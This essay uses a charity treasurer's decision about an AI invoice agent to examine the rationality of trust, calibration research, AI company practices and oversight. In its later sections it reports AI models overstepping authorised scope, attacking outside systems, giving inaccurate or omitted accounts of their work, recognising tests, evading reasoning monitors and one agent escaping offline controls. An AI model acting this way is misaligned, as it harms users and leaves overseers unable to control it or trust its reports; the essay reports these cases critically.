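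These figures assume that trustworthy agents always perform and that all others fail when it matters, but real agents are less consistent. If trustworthy agents succeed 99% of the time and others succeed half the time, an agent that is 95.2% likely to be trustworthy will perform with probability 0.952 × 0.99 + 0.048 × 0.5, or about 0.966. That is still too low for the £195,000 account.

The three quantities must also cover the same period. An agent that handles 30 invoices a month, each with a 99.9% chance of being correct, has only about a 70% chance of getting through a year without a mistake. But most mistakes would cost far less than £45,000, so the treasurer should estimate the chance of a large loss separately.

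Coleman's rule assumes the truster has no aversion to risk. But losing £45,000 might force the charity to close, which would matter more than the money alone. The economist Harvey James's *On the Reliability of Trusting* (2001) describes a version of the rule by Snijders and Keren that replaces sums of money with how much each outcome matters to the truster. This can include her regret at having trusted the wrong person. If the trustees thought closing would be as bad as losing £145,000, the treasurer would need to be about 97% confident instead of 90%.

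James also criticises Coleman for leaving out the alternatives to trust. On Coleman's rule, someone who decides against trusting walks away, but she could often buy insurance or check the work instead. Suppose the treasurer could reduce the possible loss from £45,000 to £5,000 by approving large payments herself, and that this would take £800 of her time a year. Her checks would save £40,000 if the agent failed badly, so they are worth doing if the chance of such a failure in a given year is above 2%.

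Another option is to find someone who will bear the loss. The bank in Amsterdam would not have trusted the shipowner directly, but it paid the shipyard because Hambros would repay it if the shipowner didn't. Coleman calls Hambros a guarantor, in contrast to an adviser, who risks only a reputation for good judgement. The treasurer's friend at another charity is an adviser. If the agent fails, the friend will be embarrassed but won't replace the money.

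People who want our trust can also influence our estimates. *A perceptional view of the Coleman model of trust* describes how recruiters do this in network marketing, where members are expected to recruit their own friends and family. They tell stories that present this drawback as a benefit, so joining looks rational by Coleman's rule. A company selling an invoice agent will probably have a detailed estimate of the hours it saves, but the treasurer may have to work out for herself what a forged invoice could cost.

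### Letting someone else judge

Coleman thinks *p* is often the least well known of the three quantities, and people often rely on someone else's estimate of it. Kevin Dorst, Ben Levinstein, Bernhard Salow and others have worked out a mathematical account of when to do so. *Local Trust*, a forum post based on their work, explains the version for a single question. You trust someone's judgement on a question if, before knowing her probabilities, you would rather decide by them than by your own, whatever the stakes.

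This requires that, for any number *t*, your estimate be at least *t* once you learn that hers is at least *t*, and at most *t* once you learn that hers is at most *t*. In the post's example, a forecaster called Alice predicts whether it will rain tomorrow, and you believe the following about her.

| Alice's forecast | How often she gives it | Chance of rain when she does |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 time in 15 | 100% |
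| 75% | 1 time in 3 | 70% |
| 25% | 2 times in 5 | 25% |
| 0% | 1 time in 5 | 0% |

Before you hear from Alice, you think the chance of rain is 40%. If you learn only that her forecast is 75% or higher, your estimate rises to 75%. If you instead learn that it is exactly 75%, your estimate rises to 70%, because you think she is a little overconfident when she gives that forecast. You still trust her judgement about rain, even though you don't copy her forecast.

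Suppose a bet wins you £28 if it rains and loses you £72 if it doesn't. By Coleman's rule, you should take it only if rain is more than 72% likely. If you decide by your own 40%, you decline and gain nothing. Alice would take the bet when her forecast is 75%, and you would expect to lose £2 on average when she does. But she would also take it when she is certain of rain, which wins you £28. Letting her decide therefore gains you £1.20 on average (28/15 − 2/3). You would gain more, about £1.87 on average, by hearing her forecast and then deciding for yourself, because you would decline when it is 75%.

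You prefer to decide by Alice's probabilities, whatever sums are at stake, exactly when you expect her estimates to be at least as accurate as yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy. A measure is reasonable if a forecaster expects her best score when she reports what she believes. One such measure is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0. Lower scores are better. You should expect your 40% to score 0.24, Alice's forecasts to score about 0.146, and your own estimates after hearing from her to score 0.145, so you can still improve slightly on her forecasts.

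An older principle, called reflection, requires you to adopt an expert's probability exactly. This leads to a contradiction when experts doubt their own expertise. Suppose Bob is 80% sure that he is the expert on some question. If you suppose that he is the expert and so adopt all his opinions, you must be both certain and only 80% sure that he is the expert. The weaker principle avoids this contradiction, which is an advantage because good experts often have doubts.

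The account describes what you expect of Alice, and you may be wrong about her. It also assumes that whoever uses her probabilities will use them for your purposes, so it covers a trustee's knowledge better than her willingness to act on it for you. The treasurer could accept an agent's estimate that an invoice is 97% likely to be genuine and still decide for herself which invoices to pay at that level of risk. She can also defer to the agent on some questions and not others. If the agent is right about regular bills but often wrong when it claims to be sure about new bank details, she should use its estimates only for the regular bills.

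### Simpson's case for following the evidence

So far, only probabilities and stakes have counted as reasons for reliance. People also trust each other out of loyalty, hope or good manners, and it seems harsh to call all such trust irrational. Simpson thinks these are real reasons to trust but argues that trust should normally follow the evidence.

He distinguishes two ways in which trust is valuable. Trust has *instrumental* value because it lets people do much more than they could alone, and because it often works better than threats or deception, which take a lot of effort to keep up and fail once the other person escapes or sees through them. But we get these benefits only if we trust the right people, so the benefits give us reason to look at the evidence.

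Trust also has interpersonal value, because it expresses respect and is part of friendship. If a stranger tells you the way to the station and you then ask the person next to her, you insult her, even if you are only being careful. An egoist could appreciate how useful trust is and still miss this value.

The two kinds of value can conflict. In Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*, Bishop Myriel takes in Jean Valjean, a newly released convict, who steals his silver. When the police bring Valjean back, Myriel says there was no theft, gives him two candlesticks as well, and tells him he has promised to become an honest man, though Valjean has made no such promise. Myriel has excellent evidence that Valjean steals and none that he will change, but most readers admire the bishop for trusting him.

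Simpson accepts that this is trust and that it can be admirable, but he doesn't think it is a model for ordinary life. He argues that our practices of trusting and distrusting people exist to help us trust the trustworthy, partly by encouraging people to be trustworthy. As long as these practices work well, it is reasonable to start by trusting someone who invites our trust, and to stop if the evidence turns against them. The main exception is when people are repairing their trust after a betrayal.

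He also thinks trust that follows the evidence has an interpersonal value of its own, and that it is usually the kind people want from us. This seems right, since a bookkeeper would rather hear "I've seen how careful you are" than "I have no idea what you're like, but I'll trust you anyway." The second remark is kind, but it isn't based on anything about her. Myriel was also giving away silver from his own house, while a treasurer who followed his example would be giving away her donors' money.

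The benefits of trust don't show that we should trust people more than the evidence supports. Simpson cites studies in which people who say "most people can be trusted" tend to be happier, live longer and do better economically. These are correlations, so good fortune may make people more trusting. One of the studies also found that too much trust lowers people's incomes.

### Trust that helps to make itself true

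Parents who lend a teenager the car while half expecting him to abuse the favour also seem to be going beyond the evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pamela Hieronymi denies that they fully trust him. In her view, full trust includes believing that someone is trustworthy, and the good that trusting him might do is no reason to think that he is. The son could fairly complain that his parents don't really trust him.

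The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a way to defend the parents without claiming they believe something they don't. Karen Frost-Arnold thinks trust can consist in *accepting* that someone will come through, which means treating this as true when making plans. The parents can have good reason to plan on getting the car back undamaged, and can do so even while privately expecting a dent.

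McGeer defends the parents differently. She thinks that if their son is likely to live up to their hope, they have evidence in favour of trusting him after all. Philip Pettit suggests a less flattering reason why trust can work. Trusting someone shows that you think well of him, and people like to keep others' good opinion. But if trust requires expecting a better motive than self-interest, parents who lend their son the car only to exploit his vanity may not be trusting him.

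Coleman's rule can accommodate much of this. Suppose that lending the car saves the parents £500 worth of lifts and that an accident would cost them £2,000. Then they should lend it only if they are more than 80% confident that the son will bring it back undamaged. They might think the chance is 70% if they lecture him as they hand over the keys, but 85% if they tell him they are counting on him. In that case they should lend him the car and tell him so, because *p* is the probability that he will be careful *given how they treat him*.

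Other therapeutic reasons affect *G*. If the parents think that a successful loan would also make their son more responsible, and they value this at £1,500, *G* rises to £2,000 and they need only 50% confidence. It then makes sense to lend him the car even with the lecture.

They do not have to believe anything against the evidence in either case. But they do need some evidence that trusting him will have the effect they hope for, because a confidence trickster would also like his victims to think that trust brings out the best in people. That evidence might be how he behaved the last time they gave him some responsibility.

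### What friends owe each other

McGeer's main example of trust is a friendship in George Eliot's novel *Middlemarch*. Rumours spread that Lydgate, a young doctor, has taken a bribe. Two of Dorothea's friends want to wait until he produces evidence that clears him, but Dorothea believes in his innocence straight away. Simpson treats this as a dilemma, because Dorothea must either risk being wrong about Lydgate or damage the friendship. D. O. Thomas, by contrast, thought we ought to trust our friends simply because they are our friends.

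Dorothea may have better evidence than the others, however. Suppose she is 98% sure that Lydgate is honest, because she knows him well, while someone who has barely met him is 80% sure. If such rumours are five times as likely to arise about a guilty man as an innocent one, hearing them should reduce Dorothea's confidence to about 91% and the other person's to about 44%. She can therefore reasonably go on believing in him when a stranger can't, but her friendship with him justifies this only because it is how she came to know him.

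The case is harder if the evidence mounts until even Dorothea should think Lydgate is probably guilty. She could still owe it to him to hear his side first, visit him when others stay away, and help him with her own money, all of which she can do whatever she believes. Lydgate might reply that help from someone who thinks he took the bribe is a poor substitute for being believed. But he presumably wants her to believe him because he is innocent, not as a favour.

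Trusting friends is also risky. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who trust someone tend to resist evidence against him. This protects a dishonest friend as effectively as it protects a friendship from gossip. If the treasurer's oldest friend applies to be the charity's bookkeeper, the treasurer may owe him encouragement and a lift to the interview, but she doesn't owe him access to the account.

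### Unjust distrust

Trusting someone too little can also be wrong. In Harper Lee's *To Kill a Mockingbird*, Tom Robinson, a black man, is tried on a false charge of raping a white woman, and the jury dismisses his testimony because of racist stereotypes. Miranda Fricker calls this *testimonial injustice*, which happens when a hearer's prejudice leads her to give a speaker less credibility than he deserves. In her view, the jurors ought to have believed Robinson, and they wronged him by treating him as someone with no knowledge to share.

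Some philosophers think we owe something to everyone who tells us things, whether or not prejudice is involved. On one view, a speaker takes responsibility for the truth of what he says, so his hearers should presume he is trustworthy and believe him. Sanford Goldberg objects that being entitled to hold a speaker responsible doesn't give us a reason to believe him. If your teenager says he will be home by midnight, you can hold him to it even if you are fairly sure he'll be late. Goldberg thinks we owe speakers only a proper assessment of how likely they are to know what they are talking about.

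Kelp and Simion reply that being told something is usually reason enough to believe it. That may be true of most conversations, but Goldberg's weaker duty suits a courtroom better, since jurors who hear two witnesses contradict each other can't owe belief to both. That duty is also enough to condemn the jury in the novel, because they never assessed Robinson's evidence properly.

D'Cruz points out that misplaced distrust dishonours people and prevents those who distrust them from learning what they know. Someone who wrongly distrusts another person may never discover the mistake. If the treasurer hires a thief, she will probably find out eventually, but if she turns away an honest applicant, she may never learn how good the applicant would have been. D'Cruz recommends what he calls *humble trust*, which includes being sceptical of one's own distrust when it matches an oppressive stereotype.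 This is consistent with Simpson's view, since a prejudiced person is already failing to follow the evidence.

But the evidence could be accurate and still leave the treasurer unsure about an honest applicant, who would be hurt if she turned him away out of suspicion. We can add this harm to Coleman's rule. If turning down a trustworthy person does harm equivalent to *W*, relying on him is worthwhile when

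*p* > *L* / (*G* + *W* + *L*).

With a gain of £5,000, a possible loss of £45,000 and a *W* of £10,000, the confidence she needs falls from 90% to 75%. Nobody can put an exact price on an insult, but the formula shows that the wrong of distrusting someone can count in a decision without changing what anyone believes. *W* doesn't apply if the charity refuses the applicant only because it can't afford him. He may be disappointed, but the charity hasn't implied that he would steal.

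A charity might reasonably hesitate to risk its donors' money to spare an applicant's feelings. It could instead reduce *L* for everyone by requiring every bookkeeper to get a second signature for payments above £1,000. The treasurer can then hire someone she is less sure of without singling anyone out.

### Justified distrust

Distrust can also be valuable. Meena Krishnamurthy bases her account of it on the political writings of Martin Luther King Jr., who distrusted white moderates. She defines distrust as a confident belief that other people won't act justly, and argues that it can motivate people to resist tyranny. King didn't have to think the moderates meant harm to distrust them, since people may also fail to act justly out of fear or ignorance. If he was right about them, a plan that depended on their help would have failed, so it was better to organise without waiting for them.

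D'Cruz objects that Krishnamurthy's definition of distrust is too narrow, because someone can distrust a door-to-door salesperson without expecting him to do anything wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this may not matter, since Krishnamurthy aims to explain how distrust can lead people to resist injustice, and the salesperson example has little bearing on that.

King and the jurors both distrusted people as members of a group. King could point to how the moderates had behaved, whereas the jurors relied on a stereotype about a man when they should have weighed his evidence. The right starting point may also differ from person to person. Where one group oppresses another, people are often untrustworthy in dealings between the two, so members of the oppressed group may have good reason to be wary of people others can safely trust.

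### Checking up on people you trust

Baier compares trust to a delicate plant that may not survive if we inspect its roots. If Baier is right, the treasurer may have to choose between trusting her bookkeeper and checking the bookkeeper's work.

But parents who insure the car before lending it to their son may still trust him, while those who secretly follow him probably don't. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a reason: insurance reduces the harm if he lets them down, whereas following him is meant to reduce the chance that he will. In Coleman's terms, we can lower *L* and still trust someone, but if we watch them to raise *p*, we may not trust them.

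This explains the two cases well, but many ordinary precautions do both. If payments above £1,000 need a second signature, a dishonest bookkeeper can steal less and has less reason to try. Yet a treasurer who follows this rule can surely trust her bookkeeper. It seems to matter more that the rule is open and applies to everyone, whereas the parents follow their son in secret because they suspect him. An honest bookkeeper may even welcome an audit, because it will clear her if money goes missing.

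Philosophers and economists also make different assumptions about how people react to being watched. James defines trusting a worker as letting him get on with the job without direct monitoring. In his model, workers dislike effort, but they also dislike breaking their promises, some more than others. A monitored worker who shirks may get caught and lose his wages, so monitoring gets some people to work who would otherwise shirk. If McGeer and Pettit are right, however, some people work well because someone is counting on them, and they may become less careful if the treasurer's monitoring makes it obvious that she isn't. Both effects seem real, so a treasurer has to consider which kind of person she has hired.

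James thinks an employer should compare a worker's incentives to cheat with what she knows of his character. She might then leave an honest worker alone even if he could easily cheat, and check a less honest one even if checking is expensive. But a charity's treasurer who checks every payment before it goes out will learn little about what her bookkeeper would do unsupervised. To find out, she has to check some payments only after they go out, and she should begin with sums the charity can afford to lose.

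She can do the same with an invoice agent, probably without the risk of offending it. If the agent handled every payment correctly under supervision but starts making mistakes once she checks only afterwards, she has learned something she couldn't have learned from any number of supervised payments.

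## Relying on AI agents and on the companies that run them

What the treasurer learns from those payments should change how much she relies on the agent. Reliance is *calibrated* if it rises and falls with how dependable the trustee actually is for the task. The idea comes mainly from *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See's review of research on people who work with automatic systems, such as pilots and plant operators. Lee and See used "calibrated" to describe trust, which they thought guides reliance but doesn't fully determine it. Too much trust leads people to use a machine where it fails, and too little leads them to leave a good one unused.

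If the agent handles ordinary invoices well but those with new bank details badly, a treasurer whose confidence matches its overall accuracy will still be far too confident about the invoices that thieves send. Lee and See would say her trust lacks *specificity*, because it doesn't distinguish between parts of the job. Trust can also lack *resolution*, meaning it hardly changes even when the agent gets much better or worse.

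### How well people calibrate

Researchers can measure over-reliance by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and measuring how their answers change. Shaw and Nave did this in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), with 1,372 people across three experiments. Participants solved puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong, and could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first experiment, having the chatbot raised people's accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 15 points when it was wrong. In a later experiment, bad advice still lowered accuracy even though the researchers paid people for correct answers and told them after each puzzle how they had done.

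Training doesn't seem to solve the problem either. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a small trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases, with advice from ChatGPT that they were free to ignore. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored about 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others.

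People can also fail to benefit from good advice. In a 2026 study, Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. The language models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when the researchers gave them the full description. People using the same models named one in less than 35% of cases, no better than people who used a search engine or any other source they chose. Some of the people using the models left out important details, and some ignored a correct suggestion. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details.

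In an experiment with 308 people, Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether or not the answers were correct. People relied less on wrong answers when the response included links to sources or an explanation that contradicted itself, both of which gave them something to check.

Warnings have a different drawback, which is that they can make people reject good advice. In a study of 400 people, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) tested three ways of making them more careful with a language model's answers, including a plain disclaimer and highlighting of the uncertain parts. People followed less bad advice but also rejected more good advice, so they generally got no better at knowing when to follow the model's advice.

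A warning about an adviser can lead you to make more mistakes if it makes you reject good advice as readily as bad. Suppose the adviser is right 90 times in 100, and you are right 60 times in 100 on your own. If you always follow the advice, you make 10 mistakes in 100. If the warning makes you reject a fifth of the advice at random, you make 16 mistakes, 8 on the 80 answers you accept and 8 on the 20 you work out yourself.

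In all these experiments, people could reject the advice before anything happened. But an agent that pays bills can act before anyone reviews the payment, unless somebody builds in an approval step. The treasurer therefore has to adjust how much she relies on the agent mainly through the permissions she grants, before she has seen the invoices.

### Three places to look for evidence

She needs evidence about the company as well as the agent to set permissions well. In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) set out what a user would need to know. They work at Google and Google DeepMind, which develop such assistants, although their recommendations would make demands on these companies too.

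On their account, users trust both the assistant and its developer, and each must be competent and aligned. Alignment here means that its aims fit the user's values and interests. An assistant that is good at booking holidays but favours hotels that have paid for preferential treatment is competent but not aligned. An assistant can also be misaligned by accident. If a developer trains a medical assistant on a forum where amateurs discuss their symptoms, the assistant may give persuasive advice that no doctor would endorse.

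Manzini and colleagues want evidence of competence and alignment at three levels:

- *The assistant's design.* Developers should test the assistant, watch how it behaves after release, and find out which features make people trust it too much. A friendly manner may do no harm in a maths tutor if it encourages a child to practise without misleading her about what the tutor can do.
- *The company's practices.* These include a published plan for testing and reducing risks, reviewers who are independent of the team building the assistant, and claims precise enough for someone else to refute.
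- *Outside governance.* Auditors, regulators and standards bodies should check that the company's own monitoring is sound, and users should have some way to get redress.

They argue that an assistant's design, the company's practices and outside governance are each insufficient on their own. A well-designed assistant may still behave unexpectedly when it interacts with other people's assistants, for instance when two of them try to buy the same concert tickets. Good design also can't guarantee that the company will protect what it learns about its users. The company may abandon good practices under commercial pressure, and it must keep some of them secret for safety reasons. Responsibility is hard to assign through outside governance, because the developer of a model can't foresee every use, and the firm that builds a product on it may not be able to inspect the model.

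The proposal leaves open how much evidence is enough, and most users will find good evidence at only one or two of the levels. Averaging their confidence across the levels would be a mistake. Suppose the treasurer is 95% confident in the agent's design, 95% in outside oversight, and 40% in the company's practices. If the arrangement works only when all three are sound, and they are independent, her confidence in it should be 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.4, or about 36%, rather than the average of about 77%.

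She could change the arrangement so that it no longer depends on the weak level. If the agent works well but the company is careless with data, she can let the agent read invoices but not donors' records. If the company is admirable but its agent is bad at spotting new bank details, she has to keep that task herself, since an auditor's praise for the company doesn't improve the agent. If there is no effective regulator, she should risk only what the charity could recover under its contract or afford to lose.

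A company and an outside evaluator can seem to disagree about the same model. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that, in a simulation, the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers. These findings can both be true, because a model may stay within its limits in one setting and exceed them in another. OpenAI made a similar point when it revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to say that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

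An outside tester has less reason to flatter the product, which counts in the institute's favour. But the treasurer should give most weight to the test that is closer to paying invoices, and neither is very close. She may learn more by testing the agent with a few forged invoices of her own.

### Schneier on friends and services

Manzini and colleagues hope that companies will show they deserve trust. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *AI and Trust*, a talk he published in 2023, expects them to exploit it. His argument runs as follows:

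1. We trust friends because of their intentions. We trust strangers and organisations because laws and security technology make their behaviour predictable. A friend who takes a parcel across town for you is an example of *interpersonal* trust, and the post office is an example of *social* trust.
2. We use one word for both, so we mistake services for friends. Companies encourage this with mascots and chatty social media accounts.
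3. AI will make the mistake easier, because it talks like a person and will know a great deal about us.
4. The companies that control AI seek profit, and they will profit from the mistake. An assistant may seem to work for you while also working for its owner, which makes it a "double agent".
5. The market won't prevent this, because exploitation pays and users may have no alternative.
6. Governments make social trust possible, through contract law and food safety codes for example. They should therefore regulate the organisations that build and control AI.

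Schneier wants laws on transparency and safety, with penalties large enough to change behaviour. He also wants AI companies to have fiduciary duties, like those that require lawyers and doctors to act in their clients' best interests. And he wants universities, non-profits or governments to build public models that individuals can own and run.

His account of the mistake seems incomplete. Manzini and colleagues point out that people form emotional bonds with AI systems even when they know they are dealing with a machine. If so, clearing up the confusion would not remove the danger, and a notice saying "I am an AI" would protect few people. This makes regulation look more necessary, but the law would have to address how companies use such bonds, not only what users believe.

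The prediction about exploitation is more open to doubt. Schneier bases it on search engines and social networks, which earn most of their money from advertisers. A charity that pays for a subscription can cancel it, which gives the seller some reason to serve the charity well, but only if the charity can tell when the agent is working for someone else. Schneier also mentions Amazon, whose customers pay for what they buy and still see products whose sellers paid for placement. An invoice agent could similarly steer the charity towards certain suppliers without anybody noticing.

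A more serious objection concerns what governments should regulate. Schneier says they make a "critical mistake" when they regulate AIs instead of the people behind them, since AIs "don't have agency". But agents have since broken into outside computer systems that nobody told them to attack. He can still hold the company responsible, and he should, because a company can change its practices and pay for the damage. However, safety law usually sets standards for things as well as duties for organisations. Under a health code, for example, a restaurant must keep its fridge below a set temperature. Some of Schneier's own proposals, such as rules on when AI may affect the world, also regulate systems. He has shown who should have to obey the rules, but not how far those rules should set standards for the technology.

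Fiduciary duties are useful in fewer cases than he suggests. They fit the case of the agent that takes commissions, because the problem there is disloyalty. They help less when the agent mistakes a forged email for a real one, and there the charity needs a standard of competence or a rule about who bears the loss. It is also hard for one company to act in the best interests of every client when a landlord and a tenant both use its agents to negotiate the rent.

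Finally, Schneier's argument depends on governments being more trustworthy than companies. A government might use a public model to favour the governing party, just as a company might use its own model to favour its advertisers. Schneier requires public models to be open and politically accountable, which would help where elections and courts work well, but his argument gives people elsewhere little reason to prefer the state.

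### Who should decide

The treasurer could decide how far to rely on the agent, or she could leave that decision to the company or the government. She knows best what the charity could lose. By the threshold rule, an agent can be good enough for a charity that risks £500 but not for one that risks a legacy, so a company deciding whether to release an agent to everyone can't make the right decision for every customer. But the company has seen far more of the agent's work than any customer has, and the experiments suggest that customers are poor judges of when to follow it.

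Neither party to a contract for an AI agent represents the people outside it. The patients whose health system an agent entered had not bought anything from OpenAI. This is the best reason for the state to set minimum requirements and rules on who pays when outsiders are harmed. It is a weaker reason for the state to decide which invoices a charity may delegate to an agent. Laws also change slowly, while companies update agents every few months, so a rule that approved a particular model would soon be out of date.

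It would be sensible for the state to decide what risks a company may impose on others, the company to decide whether its agent is fit for the uses it advertises, and the user to decide how much of her business to hand over. But each may assume that another has done the checking. A seller might take the developer's tests as proof that its own product is safe, and a treasurer who uses the product might assume that somebody tested it because it is legal.

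One of the company's duties is not to invite more trust than its agent merits. Nickel argues that inviting someone to hand over discretion creates an obligation. If so, the company should say which tasks the invitation covers. It would meet this duty by saying "Our agent paid 99% of regular bills correctly and missed 12 of 100 forged ones," but not by saying "AI you can trust." The duty also applies to how the agent explains its work. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, fluent explanations made people more willing to accept wrong answers, so a company that adds them to every payment may invite too much trust even if it believes it is being transparent.

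Companies shouldn't try to minimize trust, either. Manzini and colleagues worry that misplaced distrust will keep people from useful services, especially older people and communities that technology has harmed before.

### Withholding a model

Sometimes a company should not sell a system at all, even if it describes the system honestly. OpenAI reached this conclusion about GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company said on 28 September that it was shelving the model because internal tests had shown that it did not meet the company's standards. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

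According to Mint, the model sometimes carried on with a project without asking permission, and used outside tools when this was unsafe. It also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had and hadn't done. Rai adds that it was more deceptive than its predecessor. But it was less prone to what OpenAI calls "laziness", giving up when a task gets hard.

Jain described a trade-off between these qualities, and an invoice agent would face it too. Suppose the bank rejects the rent payment because the landlord has closed his account. A lazy agent stops, and the rent goes unpaid. A persistent one searches the charity's email, finds a message with new bank details, and pays whoever sent it. The treasurer wants an agent that stops and tells her why, so she needs it to be honest about its work as well as obedient.

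The decision is some evidence in OpenAI's favour. Outsiders learn little from a test that never stops a release, and this one stopped a release the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where it has often presented new products. But a company that cared only about its reputation might have done the same after a summer of embarrassing incidents. The decision also fits Schneier's view that companies behave as well as the law and their reputations force them to. OpenAI designed the tests and set the bar itself, so outsiders can't tell how close the model came to passing, or whether the company would hold to the bar if a rival were further ahead.

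OpenAI released its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, days before Anthropic was due to go public. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) says the company had also resumed training its most capable systems after cutting off their internet access.

GPT-6.2 still has one of the problems that OpenAI gave as a reason for shelving GPT-6.1. It sometimes leaves out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reviews OpenAI's report on the new model and its smaller sibling, which did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit such obstacles. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this under "Blocker Deception". Because the comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, it doesn't show whether GPT-6.2 is better or worse than the shelved model. Mowshowitz also reports that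 GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Both findings make good results on alignment tests less reassuring.

Whether OpenAI should have released it depends partly on whether users can protect themselves once they know about the fault. A programmer can run the code and see what is missing, but a treasurer can't tell whether the agent's report that "all the bills are paid" is true unless she checks the bank statement. Disclosure therefore fulfils the duty to some users better than to others, and it does nothing for those who never hear about it. The firm that sells the invoice agent ought to read the disclosure and warn its customers.

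OpenAI also advises developers to spell out which decisions the new model should leave to the user, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*. Under the suggested instructions, the model should carry on with reasonable assumptions if they are reversible, and check before doing anything irreversible. This is good advice for an invoice agent, because many payments are irreversible in practice. But an instruction works only if the model follows it, and GPT-6.1 was bad at staying within its instructions, so the most important limits should be ones the agent can't override.

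### The charity's decision

The treasurer recommends that the charity buy the agent and let it do part of the job. The trustees agree to the following terms.

| Task | What the agent may do | What enforces the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reading invoices and matching them to orders | All of it | The treasurer rereads a few each month |
| Regular bills up to £1,000, to known accounts | Pay them | A separate bank account that never holds more than £5,000 |
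| Bills above £1,000 | Prepare the payment | The bank requires two people to approve it |
| New suppliers and changed bank details | Hold the invoice and say why | Only the treasurer can add an account at the bank |
| The charity's reserves | Nothing | The agent has no access |

These terms also cover the case where the rent is due and an email gives new bank details for the landlord. The rule about known accounts takes priority over the rule about paying on time, so the agent holds the payment while the treasurer phones the landlord on the number she already has. The charity can apologize for rent that arrives a day late, but it may never recover money paid to a thief.

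Suppose the work she still does herself takes £1,000 of her time a year, so that the agent saves £4,000 instead of £5,000. With £5,000 at risk, she needs to be about 56% confident in it (5,000/9,000). She is 80% confident, so the charity would gain an average of £2,200 a year (0.8 × 4,000 − 0.2 × 5,000), and it shouldn't pay the company more than that. The sum at risk stays at £5,000 only if she compares the agent's payments with the bank statement before she tops up the account, because otherwise a thief could empty the account every month.

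She also tries to make her own checks harder to skip. When the agent holds an invoice, it shows the old and new account numbers side by side and links to the original order, because sources, unlike explanations alone, helped people catch wrong answers. She doesn't recheck every routine payment, since that would use up the two days a month she is trying to save.

The trustees answer to the donors for any loss, because they chose to use the agent and set its limits. The charity's contract with the company divides losses between the two. The company refunds any payment the agent makes to the wrong account or outside its instructions, and the charity bears losses from its own mistakes, such as entering the wrong account number. If the fault lies in a model the company rents, the company can claim against the developer, but the charity doesn't have to wait for the result to get its refund.

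She reads the liability clause, because software contracts often cap the seller's liability at a year's fees. If the annual fee is £1,200, the charity could still lose £3,800, so it either negotiates a higher cap or keeps £3,800 in reserve. She also asks the bank whether its fraud protection covers payments that an agent makes.

The trustees write down in advance what would make them stop:

- The agent reports something that the bank statement contradicts, such as a bill it says it paid and didn't. One case is enough, because she relies on its reports to find its other mistakes.
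- It tries to pay an account that isn't on the list, even if the bank blocks the payment.
- The company changes the model. The agent then goes back to preparing payments for her approval until it has passed a new set of tests.
- The company refuses to explain a mistake, or someone buys it and changes the terms.

For the new tests, she makes up ten invoices with changed bank details. If an update makes the agent miss half of such invoices, she has a 99.9% chance of catching at least one mistake (1 − 0.5¹⁰). If the agent misses only one in ten, her chance falls to about 65%, and it is lower if the agent recognises the invoices as tests. She therefore leaves the bank's restrictions in place however well the agent does.

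It must also be possible to stop an agent quickly. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got around the controls meant to keep it offline. Mint reports that a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half more hours. An invoice agent could empty the account in much less time. The treasurer therefore asks the bank to block the agent's access automatically after any attempt to pay an unknown account, so that the block doesn't depend on someone reading an alert.

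The agent might also be honest and careful but not worth having. In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced programmers expected AI tools to make them 24% faster. With the tools they took 19% longer, yet afterwards they still believed they had been about 20% faster. The tools have improved a great deal since, but the treasurer can't assume that her own sense of the time she saves is accurate, so she records her hours for three months before and after the change.

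If the charity has to stop using its AI agent, somebody must still be able to do the work. In 2025, researchers reported that doctors at four Polish clinics had become worse at finding growths during unassisted colonoscopies after they began using AI in others. They found at least one growth in 28% of patients before and 22% after. The study was not a randomised experiment, so something else may have caused the fall. Still, the treasurer decides to pay one month's invoices by hand each year, including the calls to suppliers.
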